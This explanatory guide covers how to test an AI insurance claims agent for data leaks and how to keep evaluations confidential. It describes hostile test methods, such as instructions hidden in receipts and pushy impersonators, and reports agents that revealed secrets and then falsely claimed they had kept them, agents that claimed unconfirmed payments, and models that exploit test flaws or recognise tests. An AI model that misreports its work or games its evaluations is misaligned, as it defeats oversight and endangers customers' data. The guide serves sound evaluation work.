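The evaluator starts with the dated record of the agent's set-up and traces every route by which information reaches or leaves the agent. It arrives in customers' messages, photographed receipts, policy documents and database records, and leaves in replies, emails, payments, notes for staff and log files. The evaluator might find that the agent writes a summary of each claim and that the bank that sold the policy can read it. A tester who looked only at the chat would miss a leak through those summaries.

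A map drawn from design documents may leave out things engineers added later. To check it, the evaluator can use last month's live logs to list every tool the agent called. If one of them isn't on the map, the map is out of date.

The people around a system also know things that no log records. Kim and colleagues developed their assurance framework partly to collect such knowledge. It has four parts:

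- a responsibility matrix, showing who should do what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring
- an interview protocol, with questions for everyone from executives to the people whom the system affects
- a maturity matrix, which grades both the process and its outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a report template, with one of four overall grades, including one for assessors who didn't get enough access to judge

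The researchers tried the framework on two systems. At a private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, the researchers interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One staff member who used it wanted to know how it affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out. In both organisations, people had left the project and taken their knowledge of early decisions with them.

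Six practitioners in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and gave their opinions. Most thought it was comprehensive, and they generally expected professionals to find it easy to learn. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Three wanted changes for companies that use somebody else's model, which would include the insurance company. The insurance company can't answer questions about how the model's developer collected the training data.

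The trials show that interviews can uncover real problems, but they show little else. Kim and colleagues collected no data, code or performance results from either system, so they learned little about how well the framework grades outcomes. They ran both trials themselves, revised the framework between them, and found the six practitioners partly through their own contacts. They didn't compare the framework with a simpler method or follow up to see whether anyone fixed the problems. PwC, which sells assurance, paid for part of the research. An evaluator can still use the interviews as a low-effort way to decide what to test. A claims handler might mention, for instance, that many customers write on behalf of an elderly parent, which makes it harder to tell who has a right to the data.

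### Collecting ordinary and hostile cases

Closed insurance claims are the best source of ordinary cases, once the company has replaced names and other personal details. Before the evaluator tests refusals, two claims handlers decide which claims are valid. The evaluator should report how many claims the handlers disagreed on, because leaving those out makes the test easier than the agent's real work.

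Old records usually need preparation. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where medical experts first had to mark up past reports with the correct facts and recommendations. When records are lacking, testers can write cases or have a language model generate them. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport to invent types of passenger, then generated many questions that each type might ask.

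Generated cases tend to resemble one another, so even a large set may test few distinct situations. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to list the categories before choosing cases from each. Two kinds of policy, two languages, two channels and ten types of loss make 80 combinations, so a set of 300 cases has an average of fewer than four for each. An evaluator who doesn't count might end up with only one German travel claim made through the app. Language can matter a good deal. In a 2026 contest to test AI applications for data leaks, participants from 14 countries found inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

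For hostile cases, testers go through the map and ask how a dishonest person could use each route. A tester might pose as a customer's former husband or hide an instruction in a receipt. Testers should also try persistence. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks involving sensitive information. The agents were generally careful with obvious secrets such as passwords, but they were more likely to disclose information when a pushy customer demanded it or when it was less obvious who was allowed to see it.

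The evaluator should keep the cases for the final count separate from those that anyone uses to adjust the agent or the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls mixing the two one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. If the supplier rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing 40 failures, success on those cases shows only that the supplier fixed them.

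### Building a safe copy

The evaluator can't let tests trigger real payments or emails to real customers, so it needs a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions, filters and permissions, but with stand-ins for the tools that affect the outside world. A stand-in payment tool records the amount without sending it, and a stand-in database contains invented customers.

A test copy can seem either less safe or safer than the live agent. If the engineers leave out a filter, the copy may leak information when the live agent wouldn't. If they give the copy narrower database permissions, the live agent will look safer than it is. Stand-in tools may also fail less often than the real ones. A real payment system sometimes times out, and an agent that retries may pay twice. Even the same model can behave differently from one cloud host to another, so the evaluator should record which host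 ran it and with what settings.

These differences show up when the evaluator sends a hundred recent claims through the copy and compares the results with what the live agent did. If the live agent referred 8 of them to staff and the copy refers 25, the evaluator has to find out why before testing begins. The evaluator should also check that the copy's actions don't reach anything outside the test environment, for example by having it send an email to an address the evaluator controls. If the message arrives, the copy is still connected to the real email system.

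An evaluator's set-up can substantially change the result of a test. The Singapore and Korean institutes each ran the same tasks on the same three models, using their own software. On Singapore's six tasks, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58% of runs with the Singaporean software, but in 35% with the Korean. The institutes had tried to align their set-ups, but the set-ups still differed in how they connected the tools, simulated the customer and limited the length of a run. A company that hires a second evaluator to check the first should expect some disagreement even if both are competent.

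### Running the cases repeatedly

The evaluator begins with a small batch, perhaps 50 conversations, and reads all of them. This can reveal problems, such as the agent's database lookups missing from the log, before the evaluator has run 20,000 conversations. The evaluator then freezes the version and runs the full set.

One correct answer is weak evidence that an agent will answer correctly next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. These figures don't predict how often a claims agent will fail, because the questions involve a single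 reply and no tools, and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that some model had already got wrong.

The figures also show that failures cluster. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get 16 out of 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because the models failed repeatedly on some questions and almost never on others. This affects how much an evaluator can learn by repeating the same cases.

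### How many runs are enough

Suppose the evaluator holds *n* ordinary conversations, each about a different case, and finds no disclosures. If the agent's true disclosure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if that chance is no more than 5%. The number of conversations it needs is therefore

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

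To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need 2,995 conversations without a disclosure. That rate would still allow about 40 disclosures a month in 40,000 claims. The company's testable claim allows 1 in 100,000, or 0.4 a month. To support that with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 300,000 clean conversations, 15 times as many as its whole budget allows. Two testing firms in the Singapore pilot did run tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases, but making 300,000 cases that differ from one another and resemble real ones is harder than running them.

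Dishonest claimants are easier to test for, because the company's limit implies that no more than 1 in 100 of them may succeed. By the same formula, 299 hostile attempts without a disclosure would be enough. But the formula assumes that the evaluator draws its attempts at random from those the agent will face. The evaluator can't sample from future attacks, so the result holds only for attacks like the ones the testers thought of.

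For honest customers, the evaluator has to examine more than the agent's conversations. If the database releases a record only after a separate identity check has succeeded, ordinary software tests can verify that rule, and the agent can't read or disclose the record before then. The evaluator could then concentrate on the remaining risks, such as a flaw in the identity check.

If the agent discloses data once, the evaluator needs about 4,740 conversations in total, instead of 2,995, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. Even an agent that discloses data in only 1 of 10,000 conversations has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 2,995. The evaluator should choose the number of conversations beforehand. If it plans 2,995 and extends the test to 4,740 only after a disclosure, it gives the agent a second chance to pass, and the risk of passing an agent whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 rises from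 5% to almost 8%.

The evaluator can feasibly check the testable claim on refusals, which allows the agent to wrongly refuse 1 in 200 valid claims. In a test of 2,000 valid claims, the evaluator could confirm that the agent met this limit if it wrongly refused no more than four. But an agent that wrongly refused only 1 in 400, half of what the company allows, would fail this test more than half the time. With 10,000 valid claims, such an agent would almost always pass, so a supplier has good reason to ask for a bigger test.

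Published rules of thumb aren't always reliable. In a guest article in the Singapore pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The formula above, with 0.0001 in place of 0.05, gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%.

These calculations assume that every conversation is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the evaluator reaches 3,000 by running 300 cases ten times each. If the agent handles a case correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less than new cases would. Statisticians measure this with a correlation between runs of the same case, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). The runs are worth

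n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. The upper limit on the disclosure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

If a test finds no failures, the evaluator can't calculate the correlation between repeated runs of the same case. It can estimate the correlation from an earlier version that did fail, or it can assume that repeats always give the same result and count only the 300 cases, which gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. To measure an overall rate, the evaluator should spend its budget on different cases. Repeats are more useful for the few most dangerous cases, where the company wants to know whether the agent ever fails.

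### Grading the results

Nobody can read 20,000 conversations carefully in six weeks, so software must do most of the grading. Because the evaluator invented the customers, a simple program can search every reply and email for their addresses and phone numbers. It will miss a disclosure that contains none of these details, such as "yes, she still has a policy with us". A language model can recognise this as a leak, though it may grade the same conversation differently on another day. In the Singapore pilot, most testers used language models as graders, and most also had people review results.

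To measure how many disclosures a grader misses, the evaluator can write 100 conversations that contain disclosures, some of them subtle, and count how many the grader flags. If it flags only 80, a clean result is weaker evidence, and the evaluator should divide the upper limit by 0.8. The table shows how both corrections affect a test of 3,000 conversations with no recorded disclosures.

| How the evaluator ran and graded the test | Upper limit on the disclosure rate, with 95% confidence | Disclosures a month at that rate |
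|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different cases, perfect grader | 0.100% | 40 |
| 300 cases run ten times each, correlation 0.5, perfect grader | 0.548% | 219 |
| The same 300 cases, with a grader that catches 80% | 0.685% | 274 |

The 80% detection rate is itself an estimate. A grader that catches 80 of 100 planted leaks may catch a smaller share of real ones, because real leaks aren't written to be found. The grader may also flag conversations that were fine, but this is less serious when there are few flags, because a person can check each one.

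Leigh Bates of PwC, which tested two of the pilot's applications, warns that a model may be biased when it grades an application built on the same model or a closely related one, though PwC hadn't seen this in its own tests. The Singapore and Korean institutes used a fourth model to grade their three agents, and people reviewed a tenth of the transcripts.

Agents can also appear safe because they never reach the dangerous step. An agent that gets stuck before opening the customer database can't leak anything from it. In one set of the institutes' runs, 19% of the safety checks on one model didn't apply for this reason. The institutes left those checks out of the safety scores and reported their number separately. Counting them as passes would have given a less capable agent a better safety score.

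### When the model recognises a test

Even with enough cases and a good grader, the result may not carry over to real customers if the agent can tell it is being tested. The International Network warns evaluators that cues in the input may change a model's behaviour. In the trials by Singapore and South Korea, agents rarely mentioned being in a simulation, and only in one of the 12 tasks, which involved booking flights on a complicated website. This is some reassurance, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The network says that measuring such unstated recognition is still an open research problem.

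The claims agent could recognise a test from many cues. The invented customers might all have joined on the same day, write in flawless paragraphs, or report an implausible number of lost suitcases. If the agent recognised half of the 300 cases and behaved perfectly in those, they would provide no evidence about its behaviour with real customers, and the upper limit in the last row of the table would double to about 1.4%. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no limit. An agent might also behave worse in a test that it recognises, since disclosing an invented address harms nobody, so the test could overstate its failure rate as well as understate it.

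The error caused by the agent recognising tests can't yet be corrected with a formula, unlike the errors from repeated cases and imperfect grading. To reduce it, the evaluator can mix test messages with real ones that have had personal details removed, and ask claims handlers to pick out the tests. If they can do so easily, the evaluator needs to make the tests more realistic. The evaluator can also run the same cases twice, once with an obvious cue such as a customer named "Test User 14". If the agent is noticeably more careful with the cue, the evaluator knows that recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour, and should give less weight to the agent's good results. If the agent behaves the same way both times, it may have recognised both versions as tests.

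### Why agents are harder to test

Testers can put the same question to a chatbot a hundred times and compare the answers. But an agent's second step depends on its first, so two runs of the same case can soon diverge. The claims agent might ask for a receipt in one run and look up the customer's previous claims in the other. The simulated customer also responds differently each time. As a result, only a few runs in a hundred may reach a risky situation.

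This also makes it harder to say what counts as correct. Singapore AISI suggests checking the exact order of an agent's steps only if the agent is supposed to follow a fixed procedure. For agents with more freedom, the evaluator can check milestones and the final state, such as whether the right customer received the right amount. But an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. If it reads a neighbour's file before paying a valid claim, the evaluator should record that even though the payment was correct.

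An agent's own account of its work isn't reliable evidence. In one of the Singapore and Korean trials, a customer with a secret risk rating asked for a refund. The agent noted that it must not reveal the rating, revealed it in its reply, and then reported that it had kept the rating secret. In the flight-booking task, an agent said a payment had gone through while the website still showed the payment page, then added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. A grader that reads only the agent's account would pass both, so the grader has to check the messages the agent sent and the records it changed.

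Shea Brown described a fallback to Fathom, which is to test an agent's parts one at a time. This is easier, but it can make the whole system look safer than it is. Suppose the supplier replaces the claims agent with two agents, one that checks identities and one that writes replies, and each stops 95% of improper requests when tested alone. If they worked independently, only 1 in 400 improper requests would get past both. But if the second agent relies on the first agent's check, as many as 1 in 20 could get through.

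The evaluator should also test the two agents together. It can deliberately make the first agent approve a stranger and check whether the second detects the error.

### Investigating failures

The supplier can't tell from a failure rate alone what to repair. If the claims agent emails someone's address to a stranger, the evaluator should trace the conversation back to the first wrong step. The agent may have opened the wrong record, which calls for tighter database permissions, or opened the right one and misjudged who was asking, which calls for a stricter identity check.

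Testing the intermediate steps makes this easier. At Changi General Hospital, the AI read medical reports and recommended when a patient should have the next check-up. Softserve checked the facts the AI extracted and its recommendation separately. Medical guidelines work like a decision tree, so an ordinary program could calculate the right recommendation from the facts. If the facts were correct and the recommendation wrong, the fault lay in how the AI applied the guidelines. The insurance company could test refusals in a similar way, checking first whether the agent read the date, amount and policy correctly, and then whether it applied the policy's exclusions properly.

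The International Network notes that models sometimes score well by exploiting flaws in a test, such as solution files left in the test environment. If the invented customer records contain a column headed "expected decision", the agent may read the answer there. The evaluator should read some transcripts if the score is much better than the live agent's usual performance, or if the same phrase appears in hundreds of replies.

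The company also needs to decide which failures are unacceptable however good the overall score is, as Singapore AISI recommends. If 1,200 hostile attempts produce four disclosures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts succeed. The company should fix those four anyway, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again and may tell others.

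### Reporting the result

The report should give counts before percentages: how many cases, how many runs of each, how many failures, and how many runs the evaluator left out and why. It should also describe the copy and every way in which it differed from the live agent, how the evaluator measured its grader, and any sign that the agent recognised the tests. "No disclosures in 3,000 conversations" would be accurate, but a bank might read it as proof that the agent is safe. A fuller statement could read:

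> In February 2027 we held 3,000 ordinary conversations with a copy of version 3.2 of the claims agent, ten on each of 300 cases. We found no disclosures of customers' data. Our grader catches about 80% of disclosures, and we assumed a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case. On that basis, we are 95% confident that the agent discloses data in fewer than 0.7% of conversations like these. The company's limit is 0.001%, and our test was far too small to confirm that the agent meets it. Two of our 300 invented customers had addresses that don't exist, so we can't rule out that the agent recognised some of the tests.

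## Ways to keep tests, models, data and findings confidential

The claims agent's language model runs on the developer's computers. Whenever the evaluator sends one of its 300 cases to the test copy, the case passes through the supplier's software and reaches the developer, and either company could keep it. The evaluator may want to use the same cases next year, so it would prefer that they didn't. The other parties have secrets too:

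- The evaluator wants to hide its tests from the supplier and the developer, which could prepare the agent for them.
- The developer wants to hide the model's weights and code from everyone else, especially competitors. The supplier wants the same for its instructions to the agent.
- The insurance company has to protect its customers' records from outsiders, and it also wants to hide some of its procedures. If the agent pays for suitcases worth less than $150 without asking for a receipt, fraudsters would like to know.
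- The insurance company may want to hide the findings from competitors, customers and customers' lawyers. The supplier may want to hide them from its other clients.

### Why evaluators hide their tests

Test questions can get into a model's training data by accident. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many public benchmarks, and some also train on users' conversations. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that tested language models. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because they used services that didn't rule out training on it. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked test items from 263 benchmarks.

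Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much a model's score can rise when its training text contains the test. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem maths test. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped to near the maximum. The models had memorised the solutions without getting better at maths, and they got almost none of the problems right when the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers.

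The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models companies use today. Larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on new text reduced the gain. So one stray copy of the evaluator's 300 cases might barely affect a large model, but deliberate, repeated training on them could make the test invalid. An evaluator that suspects contamination can run reworded versions of its cases and see whether the score drops.

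Scores can be inflated even when the questions are hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a single month before the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants there. The site let a few favoured developers publish their best score and withdraw the others. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even if nobody had seen a question in advance.

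Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They also found an effect closer to contamination, in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the car's emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model, and it controls the system throughout.

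### The mutual-privacy argument

In a March 2025 position paper, Bucknall and colleagues argue that an outside evaluation can't be fully reliable unless it protects both sides' secrets, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's. A developer wants to be sure that an evaluator stays within the agreed limits and handles the model securely, but the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the tests. The evaluator wants to know exactly which version it is testing and whether customers get the same one, which the developer may not want to disclose.

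Developers usually win this conflict because most evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written legal requirement could instead favor the evaluator and endanger the model's security. They found that even technical proposals for secure audits mostly protected the developer. One proposal required the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code.

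Parts of the problem have easy solutions. The developer could give each version an arbitrary identification number, so the evaluator could tell whether two versions were the same without learning anything about how they work. Both sides could also give their secrets to a neutral intermediary that runs the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control and both sides have to trust the intermediary.

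There are good arguments against secret tests. *TRUCE* asks how anyone can know that a private benchmark is any good, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when evaluators hide some or all of their methods. If the evaluator's answer key wrongly lists an unattended suitcase as covered by a policy, the supplier can't point out the mistake without seeing the test case. Secrecy can also make a test less effective. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

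Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators, but this depends on accreditation that hardly exists yet. Their second reply, that developers can help by providing more access and information without seeing the tests, is convincing. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, which Bucknall and colleagues consider an acceptable tradeoff for independence.

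Until it does, the evaluator could let an independent insurance expert inspect 30 of its 300 cases, chosen at random. The evaluator would then stop using those 30. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole set before testing, so it can later prove it didn't change the questions after seeing the answers.

Evaluators have the strongest reason to hide tests when they plan to reuse them. If they use a test only once, training a model on it afterwards can't change the result.

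### Access over the internet

Most outside evaluators send their questions to the developer's computers over the internet, as any customer would. This keeps the model's weights hidden, but the developer can see all the questions, and the evaluator has to trust it not to use them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, did not risk their fully secret questions on OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set instead. An evaluator testing a deployed system also has to trust the supplier and any other company that hosts part of the system.

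Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what customers send. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that such promises give customers no evidence that the software follows the policy. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for others, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such companies, then removed 125 of their model services from its zero-retention list.

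Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a way to catch such leaks. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers, and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The evaluator could do the same by putting an invented login for a website it controls into a few of its test cases. If someone tries the login, the case has leaked, but the evaluator learns little if nobody does, because a developer could train on the case without anyone using the login.

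A promise not to keep data is still worth having. It takes little effort, may stop an honest company from accidentally training on the tests, and gives the evaluator a legal claim if a leak is discovered.

### Working on site or receiving the weights

An evaluator can instead work at the developer's offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer this to remote access when an evaluator has to look inside a model, because the developer keeps control of the weights and theft is less likely. Voluntary visits are possible, but Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" as a general international practice. Governments may fear espionage by foreign evaluators, and AI has no worldwide inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

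Such work usually involves a nondisclosure agreement. Tlaie and Farrell suggest clear penalties, training in handling secrets, and drills for breaches, but warn against weakening protections for whistleblowers. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues propose giving only part of the audit team access, or having an AI system summarise documents that the developer won't show to outsiders.

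On-site work mainly protects the developer, which can still record any test that runs on its machines. The evaluator should therefore ask for an agreement that binds both sides. But the agreement only lets the evaluator seek compensation after a breach, and the evaluator may never find out that its questions were used in training.

The arrangement is more useful for protecting the insurance company's own secrets. The evaluator can read real claim files and fraud rules at the insurer's office without taking copies, then write test cases about invented customers. The supplier and the developer see the invented cases but not the files behind them.

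If the evaluator receives the weights, it can run the model on its own computers and keep its tests confidential. The developer then has to trust the evaluator not to pass on the weights or let them be stolen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a leading developer's weights to protect a benchmark. This risk doesn't arise with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A deployer whose supplier uses such a model can ask the evaluator to host it, though the evaluator also needs the supplier's instructions and tools to reproduce the agent. Relying parties then have to trust that the evaluator ran the test properly.

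### Enclaves and encrypted computation

In a secure enclave, like the one in Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot, neither the developer nor the evaluator can read the other's secret. According to Trask and colleagues, both have to trust the software they approved and the chip's manufacturer, and believe that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them.

Enclaves add little to the running time. Rajore and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary hardware and in an enclave, and it was about 1% slower in the enclave. But using an enclave doesn't prove that a whole service is secure. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after Moore's campaign, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

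The two sides can avoid relying on a chip maker by using secure multi-party computation. Each side keeps its secret on its own computer, and the two computers exchange scrambled messages until they have calculated the score. Rajore and colleagues tried this with the same model, and each test item took 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05. For the full test of 5,153 items, the computers would have had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both sides follow the procedure.

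With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can process a question without decrypting it, so the developer could run its model and learn nothing about the test. The start-up Belfort offers a research preview that does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer together. An insurance policy wouldn't fit in the prompt, and the preview can't hold a conversation because it keeps no history from one prompt to the next.

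### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

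A developer can do something similar with a model by first publishing a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to an answer that those weights produced it, which anyone can check with ordinary software. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that such proofs could reveal that someone had secretly substituted another model, as a service might do to save money. An evaluator could use them to confirm that a developer hadn't swapped in a better-behaved model for the test.

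Until recently, such proofs worked only for language models with up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes each, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). *Sable* also reports that FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters. The text can be up to 1,024 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. By default, each proof covers one token of the answer, though a looser check can cover a whole reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read in the text.

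Solberg's own system, Sable, handles longer texts and whole replies, but only with models of about 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and about 6 cents of computing. If each of the evaluator's 20,000 conversations fit in one such request, proving all of them would take one graphics chip about three weeks and cost roughly $1,300. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so a developer with a secret model couldn't safely use Sable for a test of this size.

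FlashProve and Sable both prove how a whole-number version of a model behaves, because a model's usual arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. In Solberg's tests of one model, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve customers the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model they use. Song instead proposes checking random samples of the original model's computation, but with his default settings a developer could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass.

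These proofs also don't hide the tests from the developer, which has to run the model and so sees the questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by South, Camuto and colleagues, showed how to prove that a model with secret weights achieved a certain score, but it used public test questions. A proof about the model also doesn't cover the claims agent's tools, the customer database or the staff who handle referrals. For now, a proof could help the insurance company if it worries that someone has swapped the model, but it can't replace an enclave if the evaluator needs to hide its questions.

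### Who gets to read the findings

The insurance company and its evaluator also have to agree on who will see the results. They can choose a restricted report, a redacted summary, full publication, or a combination of these.

A restricted report goes in full to readers named in the contract, such as the board and the banks that sell the company's policies. It can include the exact words that made the agent disclose an address. The supplier needs those words to fix the fault, but a fraudster could use them to attack the agent. The company's customers learn nothing from a restricted report, and neither do other companies that use the same agent.

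A redacted summary gives outsiders the main results without the sensitive details. Its value depends on who decides what to remove. If the company's sales staff write it, they may reduce a report on four disclosures to "no critical issues remain".

Publishing the full evaluation lets anyone check the reasoning and warns the supplier's other clients. It also makes the tests useless for next year, because the supplier can prepare for them. The company could delay publication until the supplier has fixed the faults, and the evaluator could publish its methods and results but only a few sample questions.

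The main objection to confidential findings is that companies will show only the good ones. Suppose an evaluator's test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe agent. If the supplier secretly orders ten independent tests, the chance that at least one passes the agent is 40%. With 27 tests, the number of variants Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, the chance is 75%. The supplier could then show buyers only the passing report, which would be a genuine report by an honest evaluator. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to ban developers from withdrawing scores and to limit how many private variants they can test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

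Their answer is to give the full report to boards and, in some cases, regulators, while outsiders get a summary. The company can strengthen this by agreeing to release the summary before anyone knows the result. For the claims agent, the evaluator might publish the following:

> The insurance company ordered this test on 10 January 2027 and agreed then that we would publish this summary whatever we found. It told us it had ordered no other outside test of the agent since January 2026. We made 1,200 attempts to obtain another customer's data from version 3.2, and four succeeded. We have left out the wording of those attempts. The company's board and the banks that sell its policies have the full report.

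This answer to the objection holds when someone who reads the full report has a reason to care about bad news and the power to act on it. A bank that can stop selling the company's policies has both. A board may lack the reason if its members would rather keep a problem quiet, and a regulator that never asked for the report may not open it. In many industries no regulator asks deployers for such reports, so customers often have to rely on a bank or another large business partner.

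Outsiders also need to know about every test, including those that went badly. A promise to publish one summary achieves little if the company can order more tests in secret. In the sample above, the evaluator had to take the company's word that there were no other tests. A bank could reduce the risk of undisclosed tests by requiring the company to tell the bank about each outside test when ordering it.

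Publishing everything wouldn't guarantee a fix either. Casper and his co-authors rarely found developers publicly crediting a fix to an outside finding. A bank that has a confidential report and can cancel its contract may get a fault fixed faster than a public report would.

### Choosing an arrangement

A deployer can choose among these arrangements by first identifying the secret it most needs to protect or the fact it most needs to establish. It may need several at once.

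| Main need | Suitable arrangement | Whom or what to trust | What remains exposed or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the agent once, with cases written for it | Ordinary internet access, with a promise not to keep the cases or train on them | The supplier, the developer and any hosts | All of them can read the cases, so the evaluator shouldn't count on reusing them |
| Reuse secret tests on a closed model | Secure enclave, if the developer agrees | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved software | Any part of the deployed system that runs outside the enclave |
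| Reuse secret tests on an open-weight model | The evaluator runs the model on its own computers | The evaluator | Whether the copy behaves like the live agent |
| Protect customer records and fraud rules | The evaluator reads them at the deployer's office under a nondisclosure agreement, and tests with invented customers | The evaluator's staff | The supplier and developer can still read the test cases |
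| Let an evaluator look inside a closed model | Work at the developer's offices under an agreement that binds both sides | The developer with the tests, the evaluator with the model | The developer can record the tests |
| Confirm which model gave an answer | Zero-knowledge proof, if the developer offers one; otherwise a version number and a contract | The proof software, or the developer's word | The questions, and everything in the agent except the model |
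| Keep details of an attack from fraudsters | Full report to the board and business partners, and a public summary agreed before the test | The evaluator, and the readers of the full report | Whether the company ordered other tests and hid the results |

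## Double-blind evaluation inside a secure enclave

The insurance company's evaluator could keep its 300 test cases secret for next year by testing the claims agent's language model in a secure enclave. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator sends the enclave its test cases and the developer sends its model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and erases everything else. The hard part is convincing each side, before it sends anything, that the enclave will do only that.

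### How an enclave keeps secrets from the computer's owner

Chip makers designed enclaves for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. A dishonest provider could read its customers' data, or it could run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back invented results. Trask and colleagues, whose paper describes Google DeepMind's pilots, call protection against the first "privacy" and against the second "veracity".

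Both depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which is meant never to leave it, and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so that anyone can confirm the key belongs to a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, whoever has them can forge the chip's signatures.

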